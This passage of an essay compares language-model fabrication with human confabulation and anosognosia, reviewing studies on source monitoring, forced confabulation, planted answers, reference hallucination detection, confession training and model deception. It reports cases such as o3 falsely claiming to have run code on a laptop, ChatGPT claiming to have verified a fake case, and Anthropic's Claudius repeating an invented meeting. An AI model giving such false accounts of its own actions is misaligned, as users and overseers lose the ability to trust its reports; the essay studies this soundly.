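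Schnider proposes a simpler failure that happens earlier. One of his patients, a retired psychiatrist, kept leaving therapy sessions because she was convinced she worked at the hospital and had to see her patients. Her memory of being a psychiatrist was accurate but out of date. According to Schnider, the brain normally suppresses memories that don't concern the present, and it does this before a person becomes aware of them. He calls this orbitofrontal reality filtering, after the part of the frontal lobes just above the eyes.

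| Account | What the person fails to judge | Example of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Source monitoring | Where the memory came from | Taking an imagined conversation for a real one |
| Strategic retrieval | Whether its content is right | Accepting a marriage too short for the ages of the children |
| Reality filtering | Whether it concerns the present | Leaving therapy to see patients after retiring |

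The main evidence for reality filtering comes from the picture test that separated spontaneous confabulators from other amnesic patients. In the second run every picture looks familiar, so people have to sense whether they saw it in this run or the first. Healthy people find this easy. In *No Influence of Positive Emotion on Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* (Liverani, Manuel and colleagues, 2016), 19 volunteers correctly identified 96 to 97% of the pictures that were new to the second run. Schnider reports that individual patients stopped confabulating as they regained the ability to tell the runs apart.

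Brain studies also support this explanation. Schnider found that the brain damage of 14 patients who confused past and present overlapped most in the posterior orbitofrontal cortex, and healthy people used the same area during the second run. Electrical recordings showed a distinctive response to the critical pictures after 200 to 300 milliseconds, before signs of recognition appeared at 400 to 600. A filter that works this early would help explain why patients are so certain, because they never get the chance to doubt the memory.

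Schnider suggests that the filter grew out of extinction, the ability to stop expecting a reward that no longer comes. In one experiment, patients had to predict which of two faces would have a target on its nose. Those with reality confusion learned the rule as well as other amnesic patients, but had more trouble switching when the target moved to the other face.

Strategic retrieval is harder to rule out. Gilboa and colleagues found confabulating patients who failed both Schnider's test and a test of distinguishing very similar items, so either failure could have caused their confabulations. Schnider's group then recorded brain activity in healthy people doing both tasks. Noticing that a picture only resembled an earlier one produced a signal at the same time as reality filtering did, but with the opposite polarity. This is good evidence that the two processes differ, though it doesn't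 show which failure caused the confabulations in Gilboa's patients.

Patients who acted on their confabulations also did no worse on tests of planning and mental flexibility than equally amnesic patients who didn't confabulate, which is evidence against a general failure of checking. But Schnider acknowledges that his test may predict confabulation poorly when researchers choose patients by the cause of their brain damage instead of matching them for severity of amnesia. Only a minority of people with typical orbitofrontal damage have lasting confusion about reality, so the damage isn't enough by itself to cause it.

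Reality filtering is a poor comparison for chat models mainly because it explains the wrong kind of confabulation. Schnider writes that only a fairly small proportion of patients with momentary confabulations, the kind closest to a model's answer to a question, fail his test. Strategic retrieval is the more useful comparison. When GPT-4 claimed that 13 was a factor of 9,677, it could reject the claim in a separate session, so it had the ability to check it but hadn't done so while answering.

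### Witnesses who had to invent an answer

Healthy people can also come to remember their own inventions as real. In 1998 Jennifer Ackil and Maria Zaragoza showed children and students nine minutes of the film *Looking for Miracles*. An interviewer then asked them about the clip, including things that clearly weren't in it. One group had to answer every question, guessing if necessary, while the other answered only when certain. Later, participants had to say whether they remembered each detail from the interview, the film or both. Those who had been made to guess were more likely to remember seeing things they had invented.

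Psychologists call this the forced confabulation effect, although the participants know at first that they are guessing. Among experiments on people, those showing this effect most closely resemble repeatedly questioning a model, because an interviewer demands details that don't exist and later asks about them again.

Zaragoza and colleagues added feedback in 2001. After a participant invented an answer, the interviewer either confirmed it ("That's right, ... is the correct answer") or said something neutral, such as "OK". A week later, participants had more false memories of the confirmed inventions and were more confident in them. They were also more likely to give the same invented detail again in a later test.

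In 2008 Quin Chrobak and Zaragoza extended the experiment to whole events. Participants watched a scene in which a camp counsellor stands up to make an announcement, falls and knocks food off a table. The interviewer falsely told some of them that a prank had caused the fall, and made them say what the prank was, who did it and how. After one week these participants showed no robust sign of false memories, but after eight weeks they misremembered the entire prank as something they had seen.

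Chrobak and Zaragoza later proposed that people are more likely to remember something they made up as real if it explains something they witnessed. The invented prank gave a reason for the fall, much as the clipboard glitch o3 invented gave a reason for the wrong number.

#### How strong the effect is

Riesthuis and colleagues combined 25 results from 12 studies with 1,387 participants. They measured the effect as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

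| Comparison | Results | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced inventions and controls | 16 | 0.87 | 0.55 to 1.20 |
| Forced and voluntary inventions | 9 | −0.36 | −0.60 to −0.12 |
| All results | 25 | 0.61 | 0.21 to 1.00 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.87 means that the average person who had to invent answers had more false memories than about 81% of a control group. But the effect varies a lot. Riesthuis and colleagues estimate that a new study of this comparison could find anything from a slight reversal (−0.18) to a very large effect (1.93).

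They also urge caution because the effect appeared mainly when researchers compared items within the same person. In comparisons between separate groups, g was only 0.32 and not statistically significant. But nine of those 18 comparisons compared forced inventions with voluntary ones, where the difference is in the opposite direction. The low average is therefore weak evidence that forcing people to invent answers has no effect.

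Answers that people invented voluntarily led to more false memories than answers they were forced to invent. In experiments by Kathy Pezdek and colleagues, participants watched a video of a carjacking and answered questions about it, including what logo was on the suspect's shirt, although the shirt had none. Some had to answer, while others could say "I don't know". Those who chose to answer were more likely to repeat their answer on a second test than those who were forced to. Riesthuis and colleagues suggest that voluntary answers feel more like real memories. People may also have volunteered only answers they already half believed.

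A chat model is usually in the voluntary group. It can abstain, so an invented citation is likely to be one to which it assigns a fairly high probability. Users often supply the confirming feedback too, with messages like "Perfect, thanks! How many people took part?" A researcher could easily test the effect of this feedback by sending the same question with and without the thanks.

Chrobak and Zaragoza's participants took weeks to forget that they had made up the prank. But the words in a chat stay the same, even after eight weeks, so if a model loses track of which statements were guesses, it must happen in some other way.

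### Can models recognise their own words?

In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) tested six open models with materials from a human study of reality monitoring. They used two versions each of Google's Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 3 27B, and one each of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4. All six are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026.

The model received either a pair of related words or only the first word. For example, it had to copy "pillow" when given "bed, pillow", but come up with a second word when given only "bed". It then had to label the second word "external" (supplied) or "internal" (its own) and rate its confidence from 1 to 6.

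When the question came straight away, every model recognised all of its own words. This is limited evidence of source monitoring, because the word was still nearby in the text and the models tended to answer "internal". A model that always answered "internal" would also score 100% on its own words. When the steps came in separate turns, Gemma 3 12B also called about half of the supplied words its own.

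Some mistakes about the source of supplied words began with copying errors. In the single-message version, Gemma 3 12B failed to reproduce 63.2% of the supplied words. If a model writes "sleep" instead of "pillow" and then calls the word its own, that answer is reasonable, but the scoring counts it as an error. When Gemma 3 12B copied a supplied word correctly in that version, it always identified the source correctly.

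#### The effect of a delay

In the second experiment, the model worked through 10 or 20 word pairs before answering any questions about their sources. Its accuracy averaged 47.6% for its own words and 66.4% for supplied ones. In half the conversations, it received feedback after each response.

On average, the models scored higher at recognising supplied words than their own, but much of the difference comes from which answer they preferred. The next table shows how often they answered "internal" for each kind of word.

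| After a delay | Own words called "internal" | Supplied words called "internal" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 38.5% | 23.7% | 14.8 points |
| Feedback | 56.7% | 43.5% | 13.2 points |

A model that couldn't tell its own words from supplied ones would answer "internal" equally often for both. Without feedback, the models usually answered "external" whatever the source. One version of Gemma 3 27B misclassified all its own words in 376 of 400 conversations. Feedback made the models answer "internal" more often for both kinds of word, so their accuracy rose on their own words and fell by a similar amount on supplied ones. Overall accuracy was about 57% with or without feedback, compared with 50% for random guessing.

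Signal detection theory, which psychologists use for judgments of this sort, measures the ability to tell things apart (d′) separately from the preference for one answer (c):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of the model's own words that it labels "internal", and F is the share of supplied words that it labels "internal". The function z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. A d′ of zero means the model doesn't distinguish the two kinds of words. A positive c means it is biased towards "external".

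The averages in the table give a d′ of 0.42 and a c of 0.51 without feedback, and a d′ of 0.33 and a c of zero with it. Feedback removed the preference but did not make the models better, on average, at telling the sources apart.

Individual models varied widely. Without feedback, d′ was close to zero for most of them, but Llama 3.3 reached 2.01 in the shorter conversations, which corresponds to about 84% correct for a model that favors neither answer. With feedback, Gemma 3 12B scored −0.95. Guessing would give a score near zero, so the model had kept some information about the source, but it tended to give the wrong answer.

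Ranjan and colleagues argue that the source-monitoring framework predicts the better score for supplied words, since perceived items should leave richer traces. This is hard to accept because their signal detection results show that most of the models could barely tell the sources apart without feedback. A bias toward answering "external" explains the pattern more simply. People in the human study also tended to mistake imagined words for perceived ones, but the cause may be different.

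The low scores may also have a technical cause. Ranjan and colleagues left the context length, which limits how much text a model can process at once, at the default of Ollama, the program that ran the models. Ollama's defaults have sometimes been only a few thousand tokens, and it can drop older messages when a conversation gets too long. If that happened here, some models were answering questions about words that were no longer in their input. Llama 3.3's good results suggest that it still had much of the record, but the other models may not have.

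#### Why confidence stopped tracking accuracy

In the immediate test, models were more confident when they were right. After the delay, their confidence in right and wrong answers differed by an average of 0.001 points on the six-point scale. Without feedback, confidence was 0.06 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and with feedback it was 0.06 points lower, so the two differences cancelled out. Confidence depended far more on which model was answering than on whether the answer was right.

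Llama 3.3 shows that a model can be accurate without being more confident when it is right. In the shorter conversations, feedback raised its d′ from 2.01 to 2.28. Yet the chance that a right answer had a higher confidence rating than a wrong one was only 0.34, where 0.50 would mean no relation. Ranjan and colleagues attribute this to a difference in the model's confidence between supplied words and its own. Suppose a model rates its confidence at 6 for supplied words and 5 for its own, and makes most of its errors on the supplied ones. Its wrong answers will then have higher confidence on average, even if its ratings contain no information about individual words.

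Ranjan and colleagues also point out that the feedback only marked answers right or wrong, without explaining why, so a model could easily change its general habits without learning to judge particular cases. Feedback also multiplied the odds of miscopying a supplied word by 3.7. A model that miscopied 5% of words without feedback would miscopy about 16% with it.

### Planted words and planted opinions

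Besides the markers in a conversation, a model's earlier activations can affect whether it treats text as its own. In 2025 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic used a prefill to plant an out-of-place word in a model's turn, then asked the model whether it had meant to write the word. The model answered that it hadn't. But when Lindsey also put the matching concept into the model's activations from before the word appeared, the model accepted the word as its own.

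Only the activations had changed, so the visible text doesn't explain this difference. The model seems to have judged the word partly by whether those activations made it likely. This is closer to human source monitoring than reading a label is, because the model infers the source from traces that an experimenter can fake.

Such a check might reject a planted citation, but a citation the model invented would probably pass. The model generated it as a likely continuation, so it should fit the earlier activations well. The model would then correctly identify the sentence as its own, but that result would not show whether Halvorsen and Reid exist.

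In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) studied how false source labels affect models' answers. They gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas, such as whether it is acceptable to break a promise to prevent serious harm, with answers on a scale from 1 to 7. After recording a model's usual answer, they presented the dilemma again and attributed a different answer to the model itself, the user or another AI. They then measured how often the attributed answer became more probable than the usual one.

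| Planted answer became more probable (%) | Credited to the model | Credited to the user | Credited to another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 100 | 100 | 61 |
| GPT-4o | 91 | 44 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80 | 61 | 49 |

The effect was much weaker in the other five models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They adopted an answer credited to themselves in 12 to 42% of cases, and this rate differed by 5 to 27 percentage points from the rate for answers credited to another AI.

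Much of the effect came from the word "your". In a smaller test with 20 of the dilemmas, GPT-4o adopted the planted answer 80.6% of the time when the prompt began "Note that your previous answer was", but only 13.3% of the time without "your". A person who hears a false report of what they said yesterday can check it against their own memory, but GPT-4o had no earlier answer in the conversation to check.

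The credited source mattered less once a model had adopted a planted answer. Wang and Koch next argued for the model's original answer while repeating the planted one. GPT-4o kept the planted answer about 24% of the time, regardless of which source was credited with it. In their data, seven of the eight models abandoned most of the planted answers after the counterargument, although Wang and Koch call these commitments remarkably durable.

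These were moral questions with no correct answer, and the planted position was a number on a scale. The results show that a model may give extra weight to a statement because it is labeled as the model's own, but not whether the model would also invent a sample size for a citation it had supposedly given.

### What the conversation history leaves out

In an ordinary chat, a model almost always has a record of who said what, because the conversation history marks who wrote each message. Ranjan and colleagues' results show that some models may use that record badly, at least when the models are small and the conversation contains many similar items.

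The conversation history usually doesn't show whether a claim had support when the model made it. In the witness experiments, participants similarly remember the detail they invented but forget that it was a guess. But the witnesses mistake something from the interview for something in the film, while a model can correctly identify a citation as its own and still have no record of what it was based on.

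A researcher could test how much this missing information matters by adding it. One copy of the conversation would keep the citation as the model wrote it. A second would add "from memory, not checked" after the citation, and a third would add a neutral remark of the same length. If models invent fewer details in the second copy than in the third, the lack of this information contributes to escalation. The label might help only modestly, since warnings about wrong drafts didn't fully protect the models that Cheng and colleagues tested.

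The comparison with source-monitoring failure fits better when a system rewrites the conversation history. Software that summarizes a long conversation might turn "I believe there was a 2016 study by Halvorsen and Reid" into "Halvorsen and Reid (2016): naps improve recall by 23%". The summary leaves out the hedge and doesn't show who made the claim. If another model then reads the summary, the invented study looks like any other fact in it.

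Claudius, Anthropic's shopkeeper, may be an example. Its notes described an invented meeting with security staff, and it later repeated the explanation in those notes to employees. The published account doesn't show whether Claudius relied on the notes when it did so. But a model that writes its own records and later consults them can mistake an invention for evidence, much as a witness can.

### Does dropped reasoning explain o3's laptop?

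The conversation history can also lack a record of how a model reached its answer. Transluce suggested that this partly explained o3's false accounts of running code. The system dropped o3's hidden reasoning between turns, so when a user asked how o3 had found a prime number, that reasoning was no longer in its input. o3 may then have answered as a programmer would.

Losing earlier reasoning can't explain o3's first false claim, that it had used code. That claim came with the number, before there was any earlier reasoning to lose. At most, the loss could have contributed to later claims, such as the clipboard glitch and the 2021 MacBook Pro.

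o3 could have ruled out even those later claims without its old reasoning, because it still had no code tool and no laptop when the user asked. Someone who has forgotten what they did last Tuesday can likewise rule out things they couldn't have done.

Other models have invented similar stories without losing any hidden reasoning. The version of ChatGPT that Steven Schwartz used in early 2023 didn't write hidden reasoning before its answers, yet it claimed to have double-checked the *Varghese* case. Access to the reasoning doesn't guarantee an honest answer. DeepSeek V4 Pro agreed with a user's mistake about traffic lights even though its hidden reasoning contained the correct explanation.

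Transluce's explanation works better for questions about why a model chose a particular study, because the answer may have appeared only in the reasoning that the system dropped. It works much less well for "How many people took part?", because keeping the reasoning wouldn't help if it never contained a sample size.

This difference makes the hypothesis testable. A researcher could take conversations in which a reasoning model has cited a nonexistent study and continue each one in three ways:

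1. Keep the hidden reasoning from the first answer.
2. Remove it, as some systems do.
3. Remove it and tell the model that it can no longer see its earlier reasoning.

In each version, the researcher would ask, in separate continuations, how the model found the study and how many people took part. If Transluce is right, keeping the reasoning should reduce false accounts of the search much more than it reduces invented sample sizes. But if the reasoning includes an explicit doubt about the citation, keeping it could reduce both.

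The third version would show whether models invent an account partly because nothing in their input indicates that the reasoning is missing. If a short notice works as well as keeping the reasoning, developers could use the notice alone. That might be safer if dropping old reasoning helps models avoid repeating earlier mistakes, as Sinha and colleagues suggest.

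## Anosognosia: whether a model can tell that it is fabricating

o3 had no laptop and no tool for running code, yet it claimed to have run some and defended the claim. Neurologists see something similar in patients who are paralysed on one side. When a doctor asks such a patient to raise the paralysed arm, the patient may say that they just have. The neurologist Joseph Babinski named this anosognosia in 1914, from the Greek for a lack of knowledge of disease. Doctors now use the word for unawareness or denial of many kinds of deficit after brain damage.

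Unlike H.W., who was wrong about his marriage, patients with anosognosia are wrong about their own abilities, including whether they have just done what the doctor asked. If fabricating models are like these patients, they have no usable sign that they are fabricating, and asking them to check would achieve little.

### Denying paralysis and denying blindness

Babinski's patients had hemiplegia, which is paralysis of one side of the body. *Space-related confabulations after right hemisphere damage* (Bartolomeo, de Vito and Seidel Malkinson, 2017) reports that anosognosia for hemiplegia occurs in 54% of patients with damage to the right side of the brain and 9% of those with damage to the left. The anosognosia usually fades. In one study the paper cites, 32% of patients had it three days after a stroke, 18% after a week and 5% after six months.

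The difference between left and right may be smaller than these figures suggest, because doctors usually test for anosognosia by interview, and damage to the left side of the brain often impairs speech. Beccherle, Bertagnoli and Moro (2025), in *The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia*, describe a test that uses drawings instead. The patient and a caregiver each rate how well the patient could do tasks that need both hands or both legs. On this test, 40% of 33 patients with left-sided damage overrated themselves enough to count as anosognosic.

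Anton's syndrome is the denial of blindness, usually after damage to the visual areas at the back of the brain. A patient may describe a room they can't see. *Anton syndrome after subarachnoid hemorrhage and delayed cerebral ischemia*, a case report, lists blindness, anosognosia and confabulation as the syndrome's three classic signs. Most people with this kind of blindness know that they are blind and don't confabulate, so damage to vision alone can't explain the syndrome.

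### Asking a patient to raise the arm

Doctors test for anosognosia with a series of follow-up questions. In one standard interview, the doctor asks why the patient is in hospital, how their left arm is and whether they can move it. If the patient says yes, the doctor asks them to touch the doctor's hand with that arm, and then asks whether they did.

Josef Gerstmann described a typical response in 1942. A patient who is asked to lift both arms lifts only the healthy one and maintains that both went up. In a later study of 11 stroke patients with weak left arms, five claimed to have raised the left arm whether the examiner asked them to raise that arm alone or both arms. Two more made the claim only when asked to raise both.

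Other patients explain the failure away. *Anosognosia for Hemiplegia*, a set of university lecture notes, gives the example of a patient who blames a sore shoulder. Some patients admit the paralysis once the doctor demonstrates it, and others never do. Patients can also contradict themselves, for instance by admitting that a hand is hard to move while claiming to manage everyday tasks without difficulty.

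The behaviour of patients who deny their paralysis sometimes suggests that they have information about it. Bartolomeo and colleagues describe a woman who said that she could move her left arm and leg but burst into tears when the examiner asked her to move them. *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes* reports that other such patients avoid tasks that need the paralysed limb.

In 2007, Nardone and colleagues looked for such hidden knowledge by measuring reaction times. According to *Implicit Selective Attention*, patients who denied their paralysis responded more slowly than healthy people when the distracting words were related to paralysis, but not when they were neutral. The slowing may reflect hidden knowledge, but words about paralysis might also upset anyone recovering from a stroke. A comparison with paralysed patients who knew about their condition would be more informative.

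### Naming objects they could not see

If anosognosia and confabulation share a cause, patients who deny paralysis should also invent more about other things. Feinberg and colleagues (1994) tested this in *Anosognosia and Visuoverbal Confabulation* with nine patients who had damage to the right side of the brain, weakness on the left side of the body and poor vision to the left. Only some of them denied the weakness.

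The researchers showed each patient objects on the left, first briefly and then for longer, and asked the patient to name them. The patient could name the object correctly, name it wrongly or admit to not seeing it. When the objects were shown briefly, the patients who denied their weakness gave more wrong names and admitted less often that they had seen nothing. When the objects stayed in view for longer, these patients still gave more wrong names, whereas the other patients gave more correct answers than before.

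The result resembles the difference between two models that know about equally little, one of which abstains while the other guesses. The two groups of patients did not differ measurably in the size or location of the damage, in loss of sensation or in how much they ignored the left side, but a comparison of nine people can easily miss such differences. Feinberg concluded that confabulation is an important determinant of anosognosia. The data do not establish this, because a third problem, such as poor checking, could have produced both the wrong names and the denial.

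### Lacking the information or not wanting it

Explanations of anosognosia fall into two broad groups. Deficit accounts hold that the patient lacks information about the impairment or can't use it. For example, the patient may get no sensation from a paralysed arm to show that it hasn't moved. But Babinski's patients could still feel touch and passive movement, so loss of sensation can't explain every case.

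Another possibility is that patients mistake a planned movement for a real one. Garbarini and colleagues asked patients to draw lines with the healthy hand while drawing circles with the paralysed one. The lines bent into ovals, which suggests the patients' brains were still planning the circles even though the paralysed hand did not move.

A third deficit account concerns speech. In 1965 Norman Geschwind suggested that damage can cut the brain's speech areas off from information about the left side of the body, and that the patient then fills in an answer. Michael Gazzaniga later proposed that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter" that makes sense of even poor information. This account sounds the most like a language model, because it describes a fluent system producing a plausible answer from incomplete input.

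Motivational accounts, such as the one Edwin Weinstein and Robert Kahn proposed in the 1950s, hold that patients' denial is an unconscious defence against distress. Weinstein and Kahn asked relatives and friends what stroke patients had been like before the stroke. According to *Case report of anosognosia for hemiplegia*, patients with anosognosia had more often coped with trouble by denying it. But the relatives may have known about the current denial when they answered, which could have biased their memories.

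A motive alone doesn't explain why some patients admit that a leg is paralysed but not an arm, or why it matters which side of the brain is damaged. But if the woman who wept had no information at all, her weeping is hard to explain. The two kinds of account are compatible, because a lack of clear information could make denial possible and a wish to be well could help it last. Besharati, Forkel and colleagues (2014) noted in *The affective modulation of motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia* that still only a handful of case studies had looked at the role of emotion.

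Models fit the deficit accounts of anosognosia more easily than the motivational ones. A developer could reward a model for sounding capable, as the incentives to guess show, but such a reward isn't the same as distress at being wrong.

#### Why the two can occur apart

A patient can know about a deficit and still confabulate. One man gave his examiner an accurate account of his stroke. He said that he couldn't use his left hand and that the arm was "like a sack of coal". But when the examiner asked how many hands he had, he counted three.

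A patient can also deny a deficit without inventing an event, for example by saying only that the left arm is fine. A patient who claims to have just raised that arm does both. People can also have a strange experience and recognize that it isn't real. One patient felt a third arm for years but accepted that it couldn't exist, partly because she couldn't see it.

So a model's fabrications don't by themselves show that it lacks information about its own reliability. It might have that information and fabricate anyway.

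### Asking who wrote an invented book

On a strict version of the comparison, nothing in a fabricating model distinguishes an invented claim from a fact it has learned. On a weaker version, the model's activations do differ between the two, but the difference doesn't affect the answer, much as the woman's words didn't reflect whatever made her cry. Researchers have tested these possibilities by questioning models in separate sessions, examining their activations and rewarding them for admitting errors.

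Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, used separate sessions. They asked six models, all long superseded, for five existing works on each of 200 computing topics. They counted a title as invented if a web search for the exact title found nothing. GPT-4 invented 46.8% of its 1,000 titles and ChatGPT 59.6%.

For each title, they then asked the model a direct question, whether the work existed, and scored the share of "yes" answers in ten attempts. They also asked an indirect question, who wrote it, in three separate sessions, and scored how much the lists of authors overlapped. The indirect method comes from police interviews, in which detectives question witnesses separately and compare their stories.

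Suppose a model gave three different author lists for the nap study in three sessions: Halvorsen and Reid, Halvorsen and Lund, and Meyer and Okafor. The first two lists overlap by 50% and the other two pairs of lists don't overlap, so the average overlap is about 17%. For a well-known real paper, the average would be close to 100%.

For GPT-4, the AUROC was 0.88 with indirect questions and 0.89 with the best direct question, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Indirect questions worked better than direct ones for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model. Neither kind of question worked well for the smaller Llama models.

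This counts against the strict version of the comparison, at least for GPT-4. But the indirect test compares separate sessions, and an ordinary chat is only one session. Once the model has named Halvorsen and Reid, their names are in the conversation history and it will probably repeat them, so asking again in the same chat could make an invention look reliable.

The direct questions are better evidence of what information was available to the model in a single session, because each "yes" or "no" came from one session. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that, in new sessions, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 recognised 87%. In both cases, though, the question prompted the model to check.

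Some invented references passed the indirect test. GPT-4 made up a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and named the same two authors, Hillier and Lieberman, in all three sessions, so the test did not flag it. Hillier and Lieberman wrote a real book called *Introduction to Operations Research*. The test can also wrongly flag a real paper if the model can't recall who wrote it.

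### How a familiar name suppresses "I don't know"

Researchers have also found signals inside models that affect whether the models answer. In *Knowledge Awareness and Hallucinations in Language Models* (2024), Ferrando and three co-authors used sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's activations into many "features", each tending to respond to one recognisable kind of content. They found features that respond to whether the model recognises a name, such as that of an athlete or a film. By altering these features' activations, they could make a model refuse questions about names it knew.

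In 2025 researchers at Anthropic worked out how such features interact in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They compared a question about which sport Michael Jordan plays with the same question about Michael Batkin, a name the model didn't know. The process seems to have four steps:

1. Any question in a chat activates "can't answer" features, so declining is the default.
2. A name also activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the default.
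3. If the model recognises the name, "known answer" features become active and suppress the "can't answer" and "unknown name" features.
4. Features related to the topic can then determine the answer, in this case "Basketball".

For Batkin, the third step didn't happen, and the model apologised and said it could find no record of him. When the researchers switched on the "known answer" features, it named a seemingly random sport instead. When they suppressed those features in the question about Jordan, it sometimes gave uncertain replies. The four steps are only part of the mechanism, because these interventions had to be very strong, and activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make the model refuse to answer about Jordan.

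The same mechanism can misfire. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write, but it said it couldn't confidently name one by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. Some "known answer" features were weakly active for Karpathy, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer.

Here the model seems to have treated recognising Karpathy's name as if it were knowing what he wrote. This would also explain why the models in HalluHard answered wrongly more often about obscure real things than about invented ones. An obscure real name may be just familiar enough to suppress the model's default of declining to answer.

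#### Does a fabricated name become familiar?

This might also apply to escalating fabrication, though no published experiment appears to have shown that it does. Once "Halvorsen and Reid" is in the conversation history, it may start to count as a known name, and each mention may make the model less likely to decline the next question. The Anthropic examples don't test this, because each began with a single question and no fabricated answer before it.

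The model may represent a name that only appeared earlier in the conversation differently from one it recognises from training. A follow-up question such as "How many people took part?" doesn't contain a name. The model could keep answering just because the conversation already contains a study to describe.

A researcher could measure the "known answer" features when the model first writes the citation and again when the user asks for the sample size. Comparison conversations would repeat an unfamiliar name that the model had correctly said it didn't know. If the features became stronger only after the fabrication, and suppressing them made the model stop inventing details, the explanation would be well supported. If they became stronger after any repeated name, repetition alone would be enough to explain the increase.

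### Training a model to confess

A model may have usable information about its errors but no incentive to report it. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to create that incentive by training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a second output, called a confession, in response to a system message requesting one. In the confession, the model lists what its answer should have done, assesses whether it did so, and notes any uncertainties.

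A separate reward model scores only the honesty of the confession. The score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so the model isn't penalized for admitting that it broke an instruction. The reward model judges how well the confession supports its account with evidence, so OpenAI doesn't need to know the truth in each case.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. In its hidden reasoning, the model noted that its counts might not be exact, but it still labelled each sentence with the required number. The first sentence, marked "(12)", has 11 words. In its confession, the model correctly reported that it had not met the requirement.

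Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This percentage is of all cases, including those in which the model did nothing wrong. If it had misbehaved in 40% of cases, it would have failed to confess about one time in nine when it misbehaved.

*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* gives separate results for five tests of hallucination:

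| Share of all cases | Confessed to an error | Didn't confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Didn't hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

On these figures, the model reported about 93% of its hallucinations and wrongly reported about 21% of its sound answers as hallucinations. The four shares add up to 95.3%, with no explanation for the rest. Even if all the missing cases were hallucinations that the model did not report, it would still have reported 84% of its hallucinations.

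The false confessions matter because a model that confessed to everything would also admit all its hallucinations. The gap between 93% and 21% shows that this model's confessions contained information about which answers were wrong, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that models can't tell at all when they are fabricating.

The model may not have had the same information while it was writing the answer. For the confession, it processes the finished answer again and looks for faults. Spotting a dubious citation may be easier than avoiding one. The training may also have taught the model to judge its answers in ways an ordinary chat model can't.

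OpenAI reports that almost all the missed confessions came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. The mistakes it didn't realise it had made fit the comparison with anosognosia best. The published results cover only single answers, so they don't show whether a model that has admitted to inventing Halvorsen and Reid would then refuse to give a sample size.

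### Missing knowledge and unused knowledge

A model can state something false because it never learned the truth or because it failed to use what it had learned. Kim and colleagues tried to tell these causes apart. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B factual questions, then repeated each question with different wordings, instructions and amounts of randomness, none of which hinted at the answer.

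If any version produced the right answer, they counted the error as a "semantic illusion", meaning that the model had the knowledge but didn't always use it. If none did and the model never expressed doubt, they called it a "confabulation". That word has a different clinical meaning, so "persistent error" is clearer here. A third group contained questions that the model never got right but expressed doubt about at least once.

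| Share of questions first answered wrongly | Right in some version | Persistent error | Expressed doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told only to answer | 62% | 36% | 2% |
| One instruction also allowed "I don't know" | 64% | 4% | 32% |

Allowing the models to say "I don't know" removed nearly all the persistent errors. So on most of those questions, the models were able to express doubt but didn't until they were told they could. A patient with anosognosia would not normally stop denying paralysis because a doctor said it was fine not to know.

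But one doubtful reply among many was enough to move a question out of the persistent group. The table also leaves out questions the models first answered correctly. The model Tran tested abstained on many of its correct answers when given the option, so some of the doubt here may have been general caution.

The evidence for unused knowledge has a similar weakness, since a model that guesses repeatedly may be right by luck. With a 5% chance of guessing right each time, it would get at least one right answer in ten independent attempts about 40% of the time. For the typical question that the models got right in at least one version, only 13 to 17% of the rewordings led to a correct answer. Some of these answers may have been lucky, and others may reflect knowledge that the model could rarely retrieve.

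Kim and colleagues compared how well existing detection methods found persistent errors. Methods based on a model's stated uncertainty did worst, while those that read its activations did best among the methods based on uncertainty. This fits the weaker version of the comparison, in which a model has some internal sign of the error but doesn't express it. Even so, a group of seven detectors missed half of the persistent errors that remained after the models could say "I don't know".

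The nap study doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. No rewording can recover the correct sample size because there isn't one, so the most useful thing the model could know is that it doesn't recognise the study.

### Is the model lying?

If a model can tell that a claim is false and makes it anyway, it is not unaware that it is fabricating, and some researchers would call this lying. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2025) defines deception as deliberately trying to create or maintain a belief that the model itself considers false, and looks for it in answers to ordinary questions that give the model no reason to deceive.

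The questions concern chains of people who can contact each other. For example, if Ana can contact Ben and Ben can contact Carla, then Ana can contact Carla. Some chains are complete, so the right answer is "yes", while others have a break. Longer chains make harder questions. Wu and colleagues calculate two scores, which in their simplest form are:

intention = ln(accuracy when the answer is yes / accuracy when the answer is no)

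behaviour = probability of getting a hard question wrong and a simpler, related one right

If a model gets 90% of the "yes" questions right and 45% of the "no" questions, its intention score is ln 2, or about 0.69. A score far from zero means the model favours one kind of conclusion. The behaviour score is meant to show that the model gave a false answer even though it had the relevant fact. The full versions also use reversed questions to cancel out any bias towards the word "yes" itself.

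In most of the 16 models tested, both scores rose as the questions became harder. Wu and colleagues treat high scores on both as strong evidence of deception, because a model that was only guessing should score low on intention and one with a fixed false belief should score low on behaviour.

Both scores could also rise without any attempt to mislead. A model that can't follow a long chain might assume by default that the chain is complete. It would then favour one conclusion on hard questions while still getting the simple ones right. The false factor that GPT-4 gave for 9,677 fits the same pattern. Two inconsistent answers show that a model could do better, but it lies only if it also treats the claim as false when making it.

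The clinical cases suggest the same caution. The woman who wept apparently had some information about her paralysis, but it would be odd to call her a liar for saying that she could move, since information may affect behaviour without affecting the choice of words.

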